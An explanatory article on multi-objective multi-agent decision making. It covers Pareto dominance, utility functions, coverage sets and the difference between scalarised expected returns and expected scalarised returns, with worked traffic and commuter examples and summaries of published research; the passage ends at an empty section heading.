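# Utility functions in multi-objective multi-agent decisions: choosing among policies and representing stakeholders' preferences

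## Decisions with several agents and several objectives

Multi-objective multi-agent decision making is the study of problems in which several decision-makers act in the same environment and people judge the outcome on more than one objective, such as cost, travel time and pollution. These objectives usually conflict, which causes most of the difficulty. The field draws on game theory, decision analysis and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback. *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System* (Rădulescu, 2024) gives traffic management, tax design and climate change mitigation as examples of such problems.

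A lake with a dam is a typical case. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) describes an operator who controls the gates at the lake's outlet. Farmers downstream want the operator to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the water level to stay within a certain range. Storing more water for the farmers raises the risk of flooding on the shore, and hydropower and navigation add further demands.

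### Agents and stakeholders

An agent is anything that can act in the environment, such as a human, a robot or software. A stakeholder is a person or group whom the outcome affects. At the lake, the gate operator is an agent. The farmers are stakeholders because their harvest depends on the gates, but they control nothing. Someone driving to work through city traffic is both an agent and a stakeholder.

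Stakeholders can also delegate decisions to agents. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, imagine friends who leave the choice of a holiday to software agents, one for each friend. The friends agree on the objectives: low cost, a short walk to the beach, many hours of sun, and plenty of museums within 20 kilometres. They will all get the same holiday but may value it very differently. Here each agent represents one stakeholder, but an agent may also act for several people, and some people may have no agent at all. The number of agents in a system is therefore a poor guide to how many people have an interest in what it does.

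### Payoffs with more than one number

The same authors use a small commuting problem to show how several agents and several objectives interact. Two commuters, X and Y, make the same trip. A taxi costs 20 euros and takes 10 minutes, while a train ticket costs 5 euros and the ride takes 30 minutes. If both choose the taxi, they share one and split the fare. Each commuter's payoff is a pair of numbers, one for the fare and one for the travel time, both negative because higher is better by convention.

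| X takes | Y takes | X's payoff (cost, time) | Y's payoff (cost, time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| taxi | taxi | (−10, −10) | (−10, −10) |
| taxi | train | (−20, −10) | (−5, −30) |
| train | taxi | (−5, −30) | (−20, −10) |
| train | train | (−5, −30) | (−5, −30) |

X's taxi costs 10 or 20 euros depending on what Y does, so we can't work out the results from X's behaviour alone. A policy is one agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The results depend on the joint policy, which is the combination of all the agents' policies.

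Suppose X always takes the taxi and Y tosses a fair coin each morning to choose between the taxi and the train. X's result is (−10, −10) on days when Y takes the taxi and (−20, −10) on days when Y takes the train. Each of these is a return vector, the total reward from one run of the policy, with one number for each objective. The value vector is the average over many mornings, which is (−15, −10) for X and (−7.5, −20) for Y. X never pays 15 euros on any one day. Some people care about their monthly average and others about each trip, and these concerns can favour different policies.

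A one-shot problem like this one, in which each player acts once and receives a vector, is a multi-objective normal-form game.

### The multi-objective stochastic game

Most real problems involve a series of decisions, and what the agents do now changes the situation they face next. In a town, for example, one agent might set the traffic signals while another runs the buses. The town's state at any moment consists of the queues at the junctions, the positions of the buses, and the pollution already in the air. Each agent chooses an action, and the two actions, together with chance, determine the next state. Each agent receives a reward with one number for travel speed and one for air quality, and then both choose again.

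The multi-objective stochastic game is the formal version of this description. For $n \ge 2$ agents and $d \ge 2$ objectives it is a tuple $M = (S, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{R})$, where

- $S$ is the set of states;
- $\mathcal{A} = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ is the set of joint actions, $A_i$ being the actions open to agent $i$;
- $T : S \times \mathcal{A} \times S \to [0,1]$ is the transition function, the probability of each next state given the current state and the joint action;
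- $\mathcal{R} = \mathbf{R}_1 \times \dots \times \mathbf{R}_n$ is the collection of reward functions, one for each agent, with $\mathbf{R}_i : S \times \mathcal{A} \times S \to \mathbb{R}^d$.

The only change from an ordinary stochastic game is in the last line, where each reward is a vector of $d$ numbers instead of a single number. A policy $\pi_i$ gives, for every state, the probability with which agent $i$ takes each of its actions, and $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ is the joint policy. If agent $i$ receives the reward vector $\mathbf{r}_{i,t}$ at step $t$, its return vector and its value vector are

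$$\boldsymbol{\rho}_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_{i,t}, \qquad \mathbf{V}_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\boldsymbol{\rho}_i \mid \pi, \mu_0\right].$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the probability distribution over starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The superscript on the value vector is the joint policy, although agent $i$ controls only its own part.

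Several better-known models are special cases of the stochastic game. With a single state and a single round, it is a normal-form game like the commuters'. With one agent, it is a multi-objective Markov decision process, the standard model for a single decision-maker with several objectives. In a more general version, each agent sees only part of the state and has to keep track of how likely each possible state is. Rădulescu and colleagues leave partial observability aside because they consider it unrelated to the number of objectives.

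The reward functions may differ between agents, as they do for the commuters, or every agent may receive the same reward vector, which researchers call a team reward. Team rewards are easier to handle because each joint policy then has only one value vector.

### Pareto dominance

Suppose the town's two agents share a team reward and that the town has four joint policies to choose from. Their value vectors, on scales where higher is better for both objectives, are these:

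| Joint policy | Travel speed | Air quality | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | none |
| B | 4 | 4 | none |
| C | 0 | 10 | none |
| D | 3 | 3 | B |

Nobody who wants faster travel and cleaner air has a reason to prefer D to B, since B is better on both counts. This is Pareto dominance, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One joint policy dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

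$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff \big(\forall k:\ V_k^{\pi} \ge V_k^{\pi'}\big) \ \text{and}\ \big(\exists k:\ V_k^{\pi} > V_k^{\pi'}\big),$$

where $k$ runs over the objectives. A policy that no available policy dominates is undominated, or Pareto-optimal, and the undominated policies together form the Pareto front. In the town these are A, B and C.

Dominance compares speed only with speed and air quality only with air quality, so nobody has to say how much speed a unit of clean air is worth. The town could multiply every air-quality score by a hundred and the front would stay the same. But dominance cannot rank two policies when each is better on a different objective. A beats B by 6 on speed and loses by 4 on air, so neither dominates the other. Mathematicians call such an ordering partial because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. D is mediocre, but neither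 A nor C dominates it, because it has better air than A and faster traffic than C. Only B dominates D, so if B turned out to be unaffordable, D would be back on the front.

With many agents, the Pareto front can become very large. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten traffic signals with four settings each have 4¹⁰ joint actions, just over a million, in every state. A large share of the resulting policies may be undominated, each with a slightly different trade-off between the objectives.

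Individual rewards create a different problem, because one agent can rule out an option that another has good reason to keep. In the commuter example, X's vectors are (−10, −10) for "both take the taxi" and (−20, −10) for "X takes the taxi and Y the train", so the shared taxi dominates. Y's vectors for the same options are (−10, −10) and (−5, −30), and neither dominates because the train is cheaper for Y but the taxi is faster. Agents with a team reward cannot disagree about dominance in this way, since they all have the same vectors. In 2024, Rădulescu still described extending the Pareto front to individual rewards as an open challenge.

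### Utility functions

Ranking A, B and C requires knowing how much the people concerned care about speed and about air, which the table does not show. A utility function, often called a scalarisation function, expresses these preferences. It is a function $u : \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$ that turns a vector of results into one number saying how good that vector is for someone. The usual assumption is that it is monotonically increasing, meaning that a result at least as good on every objective never gets a lower utility. Under that assumption D can never beat B, but it can tie, since someone who wants only an air-quality score of at least 3 will find them equally good. Game theorists with a single objective often use "payoff" and "utility" interchangeably, but here they must be distinguished. Payoffs such as minutes and euros are facts about the environment, as Rădulescu and colleagues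 stress, and all the agents can agree on them. Utilities belong to the people behind the agents, so two residents can accept every figure in the town's table and still rank A and C in opposite orders. Better measurement can settle doubts about the air, but finding out what residents want requires asking them, and they may prefer not to tell.

One could object that the designer should combine the objectives into one reward at the start. The best-known form of this view is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) answer mostly on practical grounds. Their example is a new train line that would spoil a beautiful view. They concede that an economist could price the view from the fall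 in nearby house prices, but argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs in advance than to choose between actual alternatives.

Hayes and colleagues also object that engineers end up making trade-offs that belong to a government or a local council. In ordinary practice, an engineer assigns points to floods, power output and missed irrigation, trains the system, and adjusts the points until its behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer makes these trade-offs without clearly seeing their effects, because a change in the points does not translate neatly into a change in outcomes. Their evidence includes two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better policies. The studies show how easily a designer who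 stops at acceptable results can miss better ones, but they cover only one device and prove nothing about the hypothesis in principle, since a better-chosen single reward might have found the same policies.

### Origins

Payoffs with several components were studied long before the software existed. In a zero-sum game with single-number payoffs, one player's gain is the other's loss, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can stop them from exceeding. No such number exists when payoffs are vectors. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) uses a set of vectors instead. Katz, in *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, states the resulting question as whether the first player can force the average payoff to approach a set chosen beforehand if the game is repeated over and over. A target such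 as "at least 4 on speed and at least 4 on air" would be such a set.

The other early line of work began with a military problem, which Fred Rigby described in a note to *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959). His operations research group was analysing a combat situation in which one side tried to move its forces and the other tried to stop it. Each pair of strategies produced both a delay and losses. Both would affect a later battle, so there had to be some exchange rate between hours of delay and casualties, but every attempt to estimate it failed. The group assumed several rather arbitrary weightings and solved the resulting games, but was not happy with the result. Rigby then took the problem to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley.

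Shapley's *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1956), the research memorandum behind his joint publication with Rigby, treats payoffs in men, ships and money whose relative values are unknown. An equilibrium there is a pair of strategies from which neither player can move to a dominating vector. Shapley proved that all such equilibria can be found by giving each player a set of weights, adding up the weighted components and solving the resulting ordinary game. The two players' weights may differ, in which case the weighted game need not be zero-sum, even though the original vectors were exactly opposed. Rigby acknowledged that the theory yields a whole family of equilibria where a numerical game might have a single solution, but said it can narrow the range of weightings that anyone needs to argue about.

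Weighted sums then dominated the subject for decades. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal-form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) traces the later literature and finds that most of the theory assumes linear utility functions, even where researchers admit that real preferences may take other forms.

The more general view came from research on single agents. Much of the earlier work there had taken it as an axiom that the solution to a multi-objective problem is the Pareto front. In their 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues started instead from the fact that someone eventually has to choose one policy, and in doing so reduces its value vector to a judgement of how good it is, even if only mentally. They argued that what counts as a solution should therefore depend on what is known about that judgement and on the kinds of policy the user will allow.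 This utility-based approach sometimes still leads to the Pareto front.

The 2019 survey by Rădulescu and colleagues extended the approach to many agents, who may share one utility function as a team or each have their own. Rădulescu reported in 2024 that her group's results on equilibria still concerned one-shot games, and that few algorithms could handle many agents and many objectives together in large sequential problems.

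## From many undominated policies to one choice

The town can run only one joint policy, but three candidates, A, B and C, are undominated. Researchers who follow the axiomatic approach assume only that nobody prefers less of an objective, so they treat the whole Pareto front as the solution and let whoever is in charge choose from it. *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems with many agents and many objectives, shows such a front for simulated agents that surround a target. In a tight formation the agents surround the target well but risk colliding, and each point on the front is a different compromise between surrounding the target and avoiding collisions.

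In the utility-based approach, Rădulescu and colleagues start from when the policy runs and reason backwards. The town runs a joint policy and gets its value vector, from which the residents get some utility. The policy with the highest utility must be available when someone makes the choice, so the planner has to deliver a set that contains a best policy for every utility function that might be the right one. Anything already known about that function makes the set smaller.

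Hayes and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The designers collect everything they know about the user's utility and decide which kinds of policy are acceptable. They use both to derive what counts as a solution, and then choose an algorithm. If several policies remain, they also design a way for the user to select one. Hayes and colleagues object to the axiomatic approach mostly because it can waste effort. The front is often too large to compute, and a planner who can only approximate it may spend much of the effort on policies that nobody wants. For example, if the town's council has promised an air-quality score of at least 4, any time spent refining A is wasted.

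### What the planner knows, and when

In 2013 Roijers and colleagues distinguished three situations. In one, the utility function is unknown during planning but becomes explicit before anyone has to choose a policy. This happens when the objectives are goods traded on a market and their prices change during planning. The planner prepares a set of policies and, once the prices are known, calculates which one is best.

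In other cases nobody writes the utility function down. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a seriously ill patient who wants a high chance of a cure and few side effects. Very few patients could say in advance how much of one they would give up for the other, but they can look at the available treatments and choose. Similarly, a local council can settle on a policy for the lake without agreeing on a formula. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which applies these methods to AI systems that serve people with differing values, also allows for stakeholders who choose directly from the set of undominated policies.

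In the third situation, the utility function is known, so one policy is enough. If the function is a weighted sum, we can convert each day's rewards into a single number and use ordinary methods, because weighting each day's rewards and adding them up gives the same answer as weighting the totals. For other functions, this can fail badly. Suppose a joint policy earns (4, 0) on Monday and (0, 4) on Tuesday, and utility is the product of the two totals. The week's utility is 16, but the product is zero on each day, so a planner that adds up daily utilities would value the policy at zero. Ordinary methods compute the value of a plan from the values of its steps, but here the value of Tuesday's step depends on what happened on Monday. The problem can therefore be too hard to solve even when the function is known exactly.

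Hayes and colleagues later added cases where the planner learns the user's preferences along the way or the preferences change. A new government may want different military purchases from the last one, and can switch at once if the planner has prepared policies for more than one set of priorities. They also describe a city that treats pollution as one objective until a map shows high levels around a school. The planner then splits the objective in two, one for the city as a whole and one for sensitive places. Policies computed beforehand cannot be relied on to cover this case, because the planner was not yet measuring pollution in sensitive places separately.

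### Coverage sets

Let $\Pi$ be the set of joint policies that the town allows, and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of utility functions still considered possible. Assume a team reward, so that each joint policy has one value vector, and apply utility to that vector. Write $\mathrm{Best}(u)$ for the policies in $\Pi$ with the highest utility under the function $u$. The policies that are best for at least one possible function are then

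$$U(\Pi) = \bigcup_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathrm{Best}(u).$$

Some of these may be superfluous, because several policies can be best for the same function. A coverage set keeps at least one policy from $\mathrm{Best}(u)$ for every possible function:

$$CS(\Pi) \subseteq U(\Pi) \ \text{ and } \ CS(\Pi) \cap \mathrm{Best}(u) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

D ties with B and C as the best policy for the resident who wants only an air-quality score of at least 3. A coverage set can still leave D out, because B serves that resident just as well. The same problem may have several coverage sets, and Rădulescu and colleagues note that finding the smallest is far from trivial.

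If the planner knows only that utility never falls when an objective improves, the appropriate set is a Pareto coverage set. It needs one policy for each value vector on the Pareto front:

$$PCS(\Pi) \subseteq PF(\Pi) \ \text{ and } \ \forall \pi' \in \Pi\ \ \exists \pi \in PCS(\Pi):\ \mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \ \text{or}\ \mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbf{V}^{\pi'}.$$

In the town it is A, B and C.

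A stronger assumption is that utility is linear, $u(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V} = \sum_k w_k V_k$, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. The result is a convex coverage set, which has a best policy for every choice of weights:

$$CCS(\Pi) \subseteq CH(\Pi) \ \text{ and } \ CCS(\Pi) \cap \mathrm{Best}(\mathbf{w}) \neq \emptyset \ \text{ for every } \mathbf{w}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Best}(\mathbf{w})$ contains the policies with the highest weighted sum under the weights $\mathbf{w}$. The convex hull $CH(\Pi)$ contains the policies that are best for at least one choice of weights.

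### The policy that no weighting selects

Suppose the town runs one fixed joint policy, with no random mixing, and a resident gives speed the weight $w$ and air quality the weight $1-w$. A scores $10w$, C scores $10(1-w)$, and B scores $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$ at every weight. At $w = 0.5$ both A and C score 5, and at any other weight one of them scores more than 5. So no weighting selects B, and the convex coverage set contains only A and C.

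Plotting the policies with speed on one axis and air on the other shows why. B lies below the straight line from A to C. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the top right corner until it touches a policy, and the ruler touches A or C first at every angle.

B is still a sensible choice for many people. It is the only undominated policy that gives the town both moving traffic and breathable air. If a resident's utility is the product of the two scores, B gets 16 while A and C get 0, because A and C each score zero on one objective.

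Threshold utilities can also lead to B. In the simplest kind, given by Rădulescu and colleagues, a policy earns a fixed reward if it reaches a required level on one objective and nothing otherwise. A resident who requires an air score of 4 is equally happy with B and C. If the resident instead values a policy at its speed score when it meets the air requirement and at 0 when it doesn't, B gets 4 and every other policy gets 0. These functions jump at the threshold, so a small error in a score near it can change the utility sharply. If the true air score under B were 3.9, this resident would value B the same as A.

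Each additional piece of knowledge removes policies from the set that the planner has to compute.

| What the planner knows about utility | A set that is sufficient |
|---|---|
| It never falls when an objective improves | A, B, C |
| It is a weighted sum | A, C |
| It is a weighted sum with more weight on speed than on air | A |
| It is the product of the two scores | B |
| It is the speed score if air quality is at least 4, and otherwise zero | B |

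This saving is justified only if the planner has good reason to believe that utility is linear. A planner who assumes linearity for convenience deletes B before any resident has seen it, and nobody choosing between A and C would know that a compromise had existed. Linear utility is reasonable when the objectives are quantities of goods with market prices. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes linear utility as simple to implement but liable to miss the intended behaviour. Hayes and colleagues describe the same problem at wind farms, where operators often use a weighted sum of power output and turbine wear, although future maintenance costs probably do not rise linearly with wear.

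The form of the utility function also affects how complicated the policies must be. With linear utility, the planner needs to consider only stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. With other utility functions, if policies must be deterministic, one that also depends on time or past rewards may do better. For example, suppose a town must favour either traffic or air quality each day and always faces the same state. A deterministic stationary policy makes the same choice every day. Alternating gives some of both, which someone whose utility is the product of the two rewards will much prefer.

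### Weights and units

Hayes and colleagues define a weight as the contribution that one unit of an objective makes to the total, so a weight depends on the unit, which people easily forget. Suppose a commuter can take a taxi alone, for 20 euros and 10 minutes, or a train, for 5 euros and 30 minutes. With weights of 0.5 on euros and minutes, the taxi wins by −15 to −17.5. If the commuter measures time in hours and keeps the same weights, the train wins by −2.75 to about −10.1, because an hour that was worth 60 euros is now worth one.

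A resident who says that speed is "90 per cent of what matters" has therefore not yet given a usable weight. In the town's original units, a speed weight of 0.9 selects A, with 9 points to C's 1. If an official multiplies every air score by a hundred, C gets 100 points and A still gets 9. To keep the old ranking, the official would have to divide the weight on air by a hundred.

Products do not have this problem. Multiplying the air scores by a hundred multiplies every product by a hundred, so B still wins. But products depend on where the scale starts. If we add 10 points to every score on both objectives, A's product becomes 20 × 10 = 200 and B's becomes 14 × 14 = 196, so A and C now beat B. A weighted sum would still rank the policies in the same order, since every policy gains the same amount. Someone who proposes a product therefore has to say what a score of zero means, whereas weights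 require saying what one unit means.

### More agents, larger sets

Like the Pareto front, coverage sets tend to grow quickly when more agents join, as Rădulescu and colleagues point out.

The Pareto coverage set can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Suppose each of $n$ agents controls one measure that can improve either traffic speed or air quality. The first agent can add 1 point to either score, the second 2 points, the third 4, and so on. Every joint policy then divides the same total differently between speed and air quality, so none dominates another. The Pareto coverage set has $2^n$ policies, which is 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten. The convex coverage set has only two, because under a weighted sum either all the agents should improve speed or all of them should improve air quality. If the agents differ in how much air quality they must give up for a point of speed,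 the convex coverage set can have up to $n+1$ policies, which is only 11 for ten agents.

Real systems are usually less extreme, since many of their joint policies are dominated. Planners can also exploit their structure. For example, a traffic signal directly affects the neighbouring junctions and hardly anything across town. Rădulescu and colleagues call such links loose couplings and consider them essential for keeping large problems tractable. Agents can also shorten the list of undominated policies by agreeing on further principles, such as ruling out needlessly unequal outcomes.

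All this assumes a team reward. With individual rewards, the result of a joint policy is a table with one row for each agent, and Felten and colleagues define a joint version of dominance. One joint policy dominates another if every agent's row is at least as good on every objective and at least one agent's row is better on some objective. In the example of the two commuters, this eliminates none of the four outcomes, even those in which somebody pays 20 euros for a lone taxi, because between any two outcomes at least one commuter has to trade money against time. Felten and colleagues know of few methods that can find the undominated joint policies when the utility functions are unknown, and the one they single out works only for games with special structure, such as symmetric ones.

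### Preferences without a utility function

The discussion so far has assumed that there is a utility function to find. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states this assumption explicitly and adds that the details of the function may not be available in advance. According to *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024), the assumption can fail because some preferences do not correspond to any utility function and some utility functions have no best policy.

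Their main example of the first failure is a lexicographic preference, which ranks outcomes as a dictionary orders words. A resident with severe asthma might always prefer cleaner air and consider traffic speed only to break ties. Among the town's four policies, this resident chooses C. A utility function can still reproduce the resident's ranking of these four, for example 100 times the air score plus the speed score. But if scores can take any value in a range, then however heavily the function weights air, some gain in speed will outweigh a small enough drop in the air score, and the resident would never accept that trade.

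No real-valued utility function can represent a preference that always puts cleaner air first and uses traffic speed only to break ties, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved. At each level of air quality, the function would have to give fast traffic a higher number than slow traffic, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different air levels could not overlap, because cleaner air always ranks higher. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each air level would need a fraction of its own. This is impossible because there are more possible air levels than fractions.

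Choosing a policy, though, requires knowing only which policies are best, not the whole ranking. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a utility function quasi-representative if it has the same best policies as the preference, even if it ranks the others differently. They prove that one exists for every finite problem with a single decision-maker if the preference is complete (the person can compare any two results), is transitive (someone who ranks B above A and A above C also ranks B above C), and has a most preferred result from every state. Lexicographic preferences meet these conditions. The theorem also covers a team with one shared utility function, because such a team can be treated as a single agent that chooses all the actions.

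This result is less reassuring than it sounds. The proof constructs a utility function by assigning whole numbers, in order of preference, to the most preferred result for each state and zero to every other result. Writing down that function therefore requires already knowing the most preferred results. The function also gives the second-best policy and the worst one the same value, so it can't guide a program that learns by gradual improvement. A function that works for one town may fail in the next.

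Completeness is also a strong demand. A resident may be unable to say that either A or C is better, or that they are equally good. One test is to improve A slightly, say from 10 points of speed to 10.1. If the resident had valued A and C equally, the improved A would now be better, but many people would still be unable to rank the two. A single utility function cannot describe these people's preferences, because it assigns each policy a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

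We can describe such a person by a set of utility functions and say that they prefer one policy to another only when all the functions agree. Formally, this is the same set $\mathcal{U}$ that defines a coverage set, but there it represents a planner's ignorance, and more information can narrow it to one function. The undecided resident may have no single utility function for the planner to find.

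### Utility functions without a best policy

With four policies one of them always has the highest utility, or several tie. With infinitely many, there may be no highest. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, gives a clear example, which needs policies with an element of chance. An agent chooses once between the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), taking the first with probability $p$, so its value vector is $(p, 1-p)$. The utility function is

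$$u(x, y) = \tfrac{x}{2} + y + \mathbf{1}\{x > 0\},$$

where the last term is 1 if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. It describes someone who cares mostly about the second objective but insists on getting at least a trace of the first. For any positive $p$ the utility is $2 - p/2$, so a smaller $p$ is always better. At $p = 0$ the trace disappears and utility drops to 1. The agent can come as close to 2 as it likes without ever reaching it.

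The function rises strictly with both objectives, so this property, which most of the literature requires, does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the function is continuous, then for every state of a finite problem there is a policy that is best from that state. The attainable value vectors form a closed and bounded region, and a continuous function always reaches its maximum on such a region. Threshold utilities are discontinuous, so they lack this guarantee, although many of them will still have a best policy.

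Even a continuous function may call for different policies at different moments. In another of their examples, the agent first collects (1, 0) and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The utility function is $\sqrt{x^2+1} + y/20$. At the start, the agent compares the totals (3, 20) and (4, 1), whose utilities are about 4.16 and 4.17, so it should plan on the second option. After collecting the first reward, it compares only the remaining rewards, (2, 20) and (3, 1), whose utilities are about 3.24 and 3.21, so it prefers the first option. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues guarantee a policy that is best everywhere only for weighted sums, with or without an added constant, and for functions that rank results exactly as such sums do. Other functions may have such a policy in particular problems.

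How serious this reversal is depends on whether the utility covers the whole journey or only the reward still to come. The agent changes its choice because, halfway through, it evaluates only future reward. Someone who cares about the whole journey would count the reward already collected, get 4.16 and 4.17 again, and stay with the plan. Rodriguez-Soto's worry applies when only future reward matters at each point. It also applies to algorithms that check a policy only from the starting state and so don't detect the reversal.

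### Falling back on the Pareto front

Defenders of the utility-based approach can answer many of these doubts by pointing to its worst case. Felten and colleagues observe that when nothing more is known about the utility function, the approach falls back on the axiomatic one and returns the Pareto front. The planner can therefore use whatever knowledge exists and is otherwise no worse off than with the axiomatic approach.

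This is a good answer for the resident with asthma, whose favourite policy is always on the front because any policy that dominated it would also rank higher in the dictionary order. It also helps the undecided resident, who can at least see both A and C but still has no reason to prefer one.

But even when "nothing is known" about the utility function, using the Pareto front assumes that more of each objective is never worse. A resident who wants slow traffic outside their house violates this assumption. The best policy for them may be one with slower traffic and the same air quality, which the front leaves out. The designers can fix this by adding quiet streets as an objective, if they learn of the preference in time. Falling back on the front also reintroduces the large sets of policies that the utility-based approach was meant to avoid.

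Adding more policies to the set also doesn't help when no policy is best. For the person who insists on some of the first objective, however little, every value of $p$ gives an undominated policy, but none maximizes utility. They will have to settle for a policy close to the upper limit, such as $p = 0.01$, which has a utility of 1.995.

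## Utility of the average outcome or average utility of outcomes

An agent that takes the reward (1, 0) once in a hundred times and (0, 1) otherwise has the value vector (0.01, 0.99). It never receives that vector, because each choice brings one reward or the other, so 1.995 is the utility of its average reward. If we apply the same function to each reward before averaging, (1, 0) is worth 1.5 and (0, 1) is worth 1, so the agent should always take (1, 0) instead of rarely.

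Researchers call the first procedure scalarised expected returns (SER) and the second expected scalarised returns (ESR). For a joint policy $\pi$ with return vector $\boldsymbol{\rho}$,

$$\text{SER: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\rho}\mid\pi,\mu_0]\big)=u(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}), \qquad \text{ESR: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\boldsymbol{\rho})\mid\pi,\mu_0\big].$$

The town's coverage sets assumed SER, as does most of the literature according to Rădulescu and colleagues. For linear utility functions the choice makes no difference, because

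$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\rho}]=\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}[\rho_k]=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\rho}].$$

For other functions, the choice between SER and ESR can matter a great deal. If utility is concave, so that variation around an average loses more utility than it gains, SER never gives a policy a lower score than ESR does. The reverse holds if utility is convex. The product of two scores is neither concave nor convex, so we have to compare SER and ESR case by case.

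### A coin flip between A and C

Suppose every run of A gives the town (10, 0), every run of B gives (4, 4), and every run of C gives (0, 10). Each morning the town tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C. A resident's utility is the product of the two scores.

| Policy | Average vector | Utility under SER | Utility under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C every day | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
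| B every day | (4, 4) | 16 | 16 |
| Coin flip | (5, 5) | 25 | 0 |

The coin flip wins under SER, but B wins under ESR because the coin flip leaves every day with either no moving traffic or no clean air, which makes it worthless. B is undominated only if the town cannot mix policies at random. If it can, the coin flip's average outcome beats B on both objectives, so a planner who looks only at value vectors will discard B.

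The gap between SER and ESR depends on how long a period the resident judges. Suppose utility is the product of the average scores over $n$ days, with a fresh toss each day. The expected utility of the coin flip is then $25(1-1/n)$. This is 12.5 for two days, which is still worse than B, and about 16.7 for three days, which is slightly better. For a month it is about 24.2. So ESR approaches SER as the period grows and luck evens out. The town could also alternate between A and C, which gives exactly 25 over every two days without a coin.

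Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, give a two-step problem with very similar numbers, where utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two totals. The best SER policy chooses between two extreme actions at random and reaches log 25, which no deterministic policy matches in this example. The best ESR policy takes a middle action and gets log 16, while the random policy's expected utility is only log 9. Under ESR, choosing at random between two options can never beat the better option, because the expected utility of the random choice is an average of theirs.

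ESR can require memory instead. Suppose the town randomly receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) on Monday and chooses between the same two rewards on Tuesday. If it always picks the opposite of Monday's reward, it ends with (4, 4) and a product of 16. If it tosses a coin on Tuesday, half of the weeks end with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so the expected utility falls to 8. SER gives both policies 16, since both average (4, 4).

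Algorithms for ESR therefore often add the reward collected so far to the state. Kim and colleagues also give the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in utility that the step causes. On Monday utility stays at zero, and on Tuesday it rises by 16 if the agent picks the opposite reward. These changes add up to the utility of the whole run, so ordinary methods can maximise it. Under SER, utility can't be split into steps this way, because an action's value depends on the policy's average outcome over all runs, including those in which the agent acts differently.

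### When each criterion fits

Rădulescu and colleagues recommend SER when someone runs a policy many times and gets utility from the average, and ESR when the result of a single run matters. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) illustrate the first case with a company that edits large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. They illustrate the second with a patient who will undergo a treatment once. If that patient gets the side effects without the cure, a good average over all patients does little to make up for it.

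Running a policy many times is not enough to justify SER, though. A hospital may give the same treatment to thousands of people, and its drug budget will depend on the average, but each patient goes through the treatment once. The runs must also be independent enough for their outcomes to average out. If the town tosses its coin once and then keeps A or C for good, the value vector is still (5, 5) and the utility under SER is still 25, but the residents get a utility of 0 for as long as the policy lasts.

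Some harms in one episode can't be offset by better results in others. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in a survival game where killing harmless animals is an easy way to score. One agent had an ESR utility that gave it credit for its score only in games with at most one killing. Another had a limit on its average number of killings, and a third maximised a weighted sum of score and killings. The researchers compared agents with similar average scores over about 2,400 games each. The ESR agent killed more than one animal in 0.4 per cent of games, the agent with the average limit in 1.3 per cent, and the weighted-sum agent in 13.8 per cent.

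The last figure is weak evidence about SER, because a weighted sum gives the same result under both criteria. The agent with the average limit is a better comparison, and it differs little from the ESR agent. The difference was much larger in a second task with a limit on cutting wood, where the ESR agent exceeded the limit by more than one unit in 10 per cent of games and the agent with the average limit did so in 55 per cent. Both results come from one game and three training runs per method, and one of the runs in the wood task failed. Singh and colleagues accept that averages are the right target for things like power or bandwidth, where low use on one day makes up for high use on another.

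### The independence axiom

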